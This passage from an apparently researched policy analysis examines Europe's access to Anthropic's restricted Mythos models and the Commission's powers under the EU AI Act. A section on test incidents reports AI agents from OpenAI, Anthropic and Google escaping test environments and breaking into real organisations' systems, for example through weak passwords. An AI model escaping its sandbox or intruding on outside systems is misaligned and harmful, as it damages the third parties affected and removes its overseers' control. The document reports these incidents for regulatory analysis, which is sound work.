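Britain, which negotiates for itself, clearly did better than the EU on evaluation access. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April, five months before ENISA could test Mythos 5.

British banks may have had no more access than EU banks. The sources who told Reuters in April that European banks would soon have the model expected British banks to get it too. On 1 June The Next Web mentioned in passing that British financial institutions had recently received access, but named none. Two weeks earlier, Payment Expert said it understood that no European institution was in the programme, and warned that British and EU banks might struggle to match their American rivals.

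Britain most likely got access because of its testing institute, which the government set up in 2023 and which had tested earlier Anthropic models before their release. Anthropic therefore knew the institute's staff and could expect useful criticism from them. ENISA had no comparable public record of testing frontier models, so Anthropic had more to work out with it. But an insider told Techzine that the British institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 either.

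Good relations with Washington may matter more for banks. Semafor reported that three Japanese banks got access to Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests that the meeting helped, though Anthropic may have planned to admit the banks anyway. Britain's close ties with American intelligence may have helped it in April, but the June ban on foreign nationals made no exception for allies. Good relations with Washington seem to help when officials decide on particular organisations, but not when they impose a general ban.

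There is less reason to attribute Britain's success to its being a single negotiator, since Germany was one too and had only a briefing by mid-April. The Commission was also the EU's sole negotiator in the talks about ENISA. The conditions and the American restrictions prolonged those talks, and there is no public evidence that disputes between member states delayed them.

There are too few cases to separate the three explanations properly. Britain had all three advantages, and Japan also has an AI safety institute. But a European country that wants early access for its experts would probably do better to build a testing team, as Bitkom proposed for Germany, than to break away from the Commission's talks.

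## What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 through talks with Anthropic, although by then the Commission could also have used the AI Act. Since 2 August it has been able to demand information about the most capable models, test them, restrict their sale and fine their developers. But the Act does not oblige a developer to supply a restricted model to the large bank in Madrid. It is meant to protect Europeans from dangerous models, so the strongest order the Commission can give is to take a model off the market.

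### What developers have to do

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do serious harm across the EU, for example to public safety. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can add others, as the law firm Steptoe explains. A model that can do what Mythos 5 does would very probably qualify by one of these two routes.

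The duties are in the European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). The developer of such a model must:

- test it by recognised methods, which include attacking it as a malicious user would;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using it;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
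- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet these duties, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Under the code, developers should have qualified outsiders test their models and should send the AI Office any resulting reports.

### The Commission's powers

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it might mean for Mythos 5 |
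|---|---|---|
| Demand information (Article 91) | To check whether a developer is complying | Anthropic hands over the results of its own hacking tests |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | When that information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | Experts test whether the safeguards stop it from writing attacks |
| Request measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate; for extra safeguards, an evaluation must first have raised serious concern | Anthropic tightens the safeguards or stops supplying the model in the EU |
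| Fine the developer (Article 101) | After a deliberate or negligent breach, or a refusal to give information or access | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access to it or even its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The request must state the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline. A scientific panel that advises the AI Office can prompt an evaluation by formally warning of a risk.

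The European Union's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) lets the Commission request measures from a developer, and the Commission can fine one that ignores a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk up to €1.5 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. The Commission must hear the developer before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

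The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission has also reserved the right to interview companies' staff and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, Fortune (2026) reported.

### What is left to national authorities

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce these duties. If Germany's BSI found that Mythos 5 would readily attack waterworks, it could warn German waterworks and send its evidence to the AI Office, but it couldn't fine Anthropic under the Act. Member states have a say through the AI Board, where each has a representative. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model.

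National authorities supervise many of the products that companies build with AI, such as a program that decides who gets a loan. The EU has postponed the rules for these high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those that are part of a regulated product, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The European Commission says the same amendments also centralise oversight of systems built on general-purpose models in its AI Office.

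None of this stops France or Poland from negotiating its own access.

### A right to test and a right to buy

In May, when the EU still had no access to Mythos Preview, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it would use the powers it was due to gain in August to obtain access "if needed", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Virkkunen also said access would become mandatory where necessary, Agence Europe reported. Both were talking about access for the regulator.

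Suppose the AI Office gets access to Mythos 5 for an evaluation. Its experts try 500 ways of getting the model to attack a simulated power station, and 20 succeed. The Commission could then require Anthropic to fix those weaknesses. But the experts couldn't share their access with the Madrid bank or use it to search the bank's payment code, because neither would help establish whether Anthropic was complying with the Act or whether the model was dangerous.

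The bank couldn't use a complaint to force Anthropic to give it access either. Article 89 lets companies that build AI products on a model complain that its developer has broken the rules, but turning away a customer doesn't break them. The code of practice gives staged access as an example of a safety measure, as the European Commission noted in its Action Plan. The Commission would therefore struggle to argue that Anthropic was breaching the Act by doing what the code suggests.

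Competition law is a more natural basis for a duty to supply, but the bank would find such a case hard to win. It would first have to show that Anthropic dominated a market. In *Bronner* (1998), the Court of Justice held that a dominant company's refusal to supply was unlawful only if the product was indispensable, the refusal would eliminate competition from the company asking, and there was no objective justification for it. In *Android Auto* (2025), the Court relaxed this test for platforms that a company has designed for others to use. Anthropic could still argue that the risk of misuse justified its refusal and that OpenAI was an alternative supplier.

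### Models that are not on the EU market

The Commission's right to test a model may depend on whether the developer supplies it in Europe. The Act applies to models on the EU market, which means models their developers supply there in the course of business, even free of charge. One European customer could be enough. Mythos 5, for example, would be on the market if Anthropic supplied it to a company like Euroclear. In April, when the known users of Mythos Preview were American, Anthropic could have argued that the Act didn't yet apply.

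The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models at this stage.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. In September it told Tech Policy Press that developers' duties cover a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Regnier later said that the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a developer lost control of a model and this affected the EU market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). An unnamed Commission official was more cautious and said that the rules would not apply during testing but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione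 europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

The Act's wording gives the Commission some support. Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development", which would mean little if a developer could ignore them until release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an agent (an AI program that carries out tasks by itself) was in real-world conditions once it was breaking into other companies' computers. A developer would reply that this exclusion applies to tests that companies deliberately run outside the laboratory, not to accidents.

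Four members of the European Parliament disagree with the Commission and argue that the Act's rules don't apply to research and testing at all. One of them, Brando Benifei, led Parliament's negotiations on the Act. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He regards the Act as a product law based on the idea of placing something on the market.

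The Commission's case is strongest for a model that was already on sale in the EU when the accident happened, because the exemption covers only the period before a model goes on sale, and weakest for a model that no European has ever been able to use. That is a problem for anyone who hoped the Act would open up Mythos Preview in the spring, because a developer that gives Europeans less access has a stronger argument that the Commission has no right to test its model.

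American law could also prevent a company from complying. If the Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5 in mid-June, Anthropic could not have granted it without breaking the American order of 12 June, because the Commission's experts are foreign nationals. The Commission could have threatened a fine, but threatening to withdraw the model from the EU market would have had no effect, since Anthropic had already switched it off.

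### The test incidents

This legal question became urgent over the summer, when AI agents escaped from tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

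Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations. The company's testing partner, Irregular, had set up an exercise wrongly, so the model had a real internet connection when it was supposed to be in a simulation. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Claude used fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test, Soares wrote.

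OpenAI's agents had already escaped in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software components. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not sent it the report the Act requires. The duty to report applied at the time, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

If an escaped agent harms a company, the company gets nothing from a fine under the Act and would have to sue under national law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software but lets only individuals claim compensation, and the Commission has abandoned a separate proposal on liability for AI.

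### From questions to a possible investigation

By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Some requests covered safety and security, and others covered training data. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) notes that some developers did not receive the security questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

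Virkkunen described the security requests in speeches on 9 and 14 October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction*. The requests covered how developers secure their models, including whether the models run in environments they can't break out of, how outsiders test them, and how the companies monitor their use. Virkkunen named no company in her 14 October speech in Dublin, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

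The Commission sent its specific questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that Virkkunen gave this date to Portuguese journalists in Lisbon the following week. She said all the companies had answered the earlier requests, and that the Commission had now sent OpenAI and Anthropic "more questions". Press reports that date the questions to October probably confuse them with the broader requests.

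The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. The answer about models may matter most legally, because it will show whether any of them was already on the European market. Virkkunen said the companies had sent incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She thinks companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

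The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not opened a formal investigation by that date, despite the headlines in October. Bloomberg's sources suggested that if it does open one, it might avoid the argument about testing by claiming that the companies assessed the risks of their own research badly.

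### Who would test the models

An evaluation under Article 92 needs people who can judge whether a model is dangerous, and the AI Office has few of them. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The New Indian Express later put the total at about 125, so the two counts probably include different people. Fortune reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but Benifei thinks it needs far more.

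The Commission has therefore hired a consortium led by the consultancy Capgemini, which also includes Wavestone, another consultancy, and LNE, France's national testing laboratory. ITPro reports that Capgemini will study new kinds of AI-assisted attack, build tools for testing models, design methods for checking compliance and carry out assessments when the AI Office asks for them. The Commission could use the consortium if it decides to evaluate Mythos 5 this winter. The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before its release, though ITPro suggests that the project could lead to compulsory audits before a model goes on sale.

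The European Commission wants the evaluation capacity planned for 2027 to give developers a European option for testing models before release, because most of the leading organisations that do this are outside the EU. It would have to cover cybersecurity and could also cover other dangers, such as the misuse of biology. Developers could use it to meet the code's requirement for outside testing, and the AI Office could use its results. The Commission still has to choose who will run it.

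### Whether enforcement brings access, delay or American retaliation

In May, Carlos Cuerpo wanted ministers to consider using the AI Act to get access to the models. The Act gives the Commission some bargaining power. A developer that earns €4 billion a year in the EU would rather cooperate than lose those sales, and might offer something extra to stay on good terms with its regulator.

But the Commission couldn't openly drop an investigation in exchange for access to a model. If it offered to do so in return for 30 European banks getting Mythos 5, Anthropic could ask the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision as a misuse of powers. A lawful bargain would have to reduce a systemic risk. For example, Anthropic might promise to give European software suppliers a new model two months before its general release, so that they could fix their products before attackers got it. Article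 93 lets the Commission make such commitments binding, but only if the developer offers them.

There is little evidence so far that enforcement has brought access. ENISA received Mythos 5 within six weeks of the powers taking effect, but Anthropic and OpenAI had made offers to European institutions before then. The powers have been more useful for getting information, since companies answered the Commission's requests.

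There is also little evidence that the Act delays releases. No developer appears to have publicly cited the Act as its reason for withholding a restricted model from Europeans, and the known delays in 2026 came from Anthropic's own caution and from the American government. The worry is still reasonable, because a developer that found the Act burdensome could avoid its duties by keeping a model out of Europe and cite safety as the reason.

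The information requests risk provoking Washington, although no American retaliation over them has been reported. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal investigations to increase the tension. An anonymous EU official told The New Indian Express that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. Fear of retaliation may therefore weaken enforcement even if Washington does not retaliate.

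Virkkunen answers the charge that Europe is singling out American companies by saying that several US states are also investigating the incidents, ECO reported. Still, if the Commission opens proceedings this winter, European banks will be applying for Anthropic's highest tier of access at the same time, and the US government helps review those applications.
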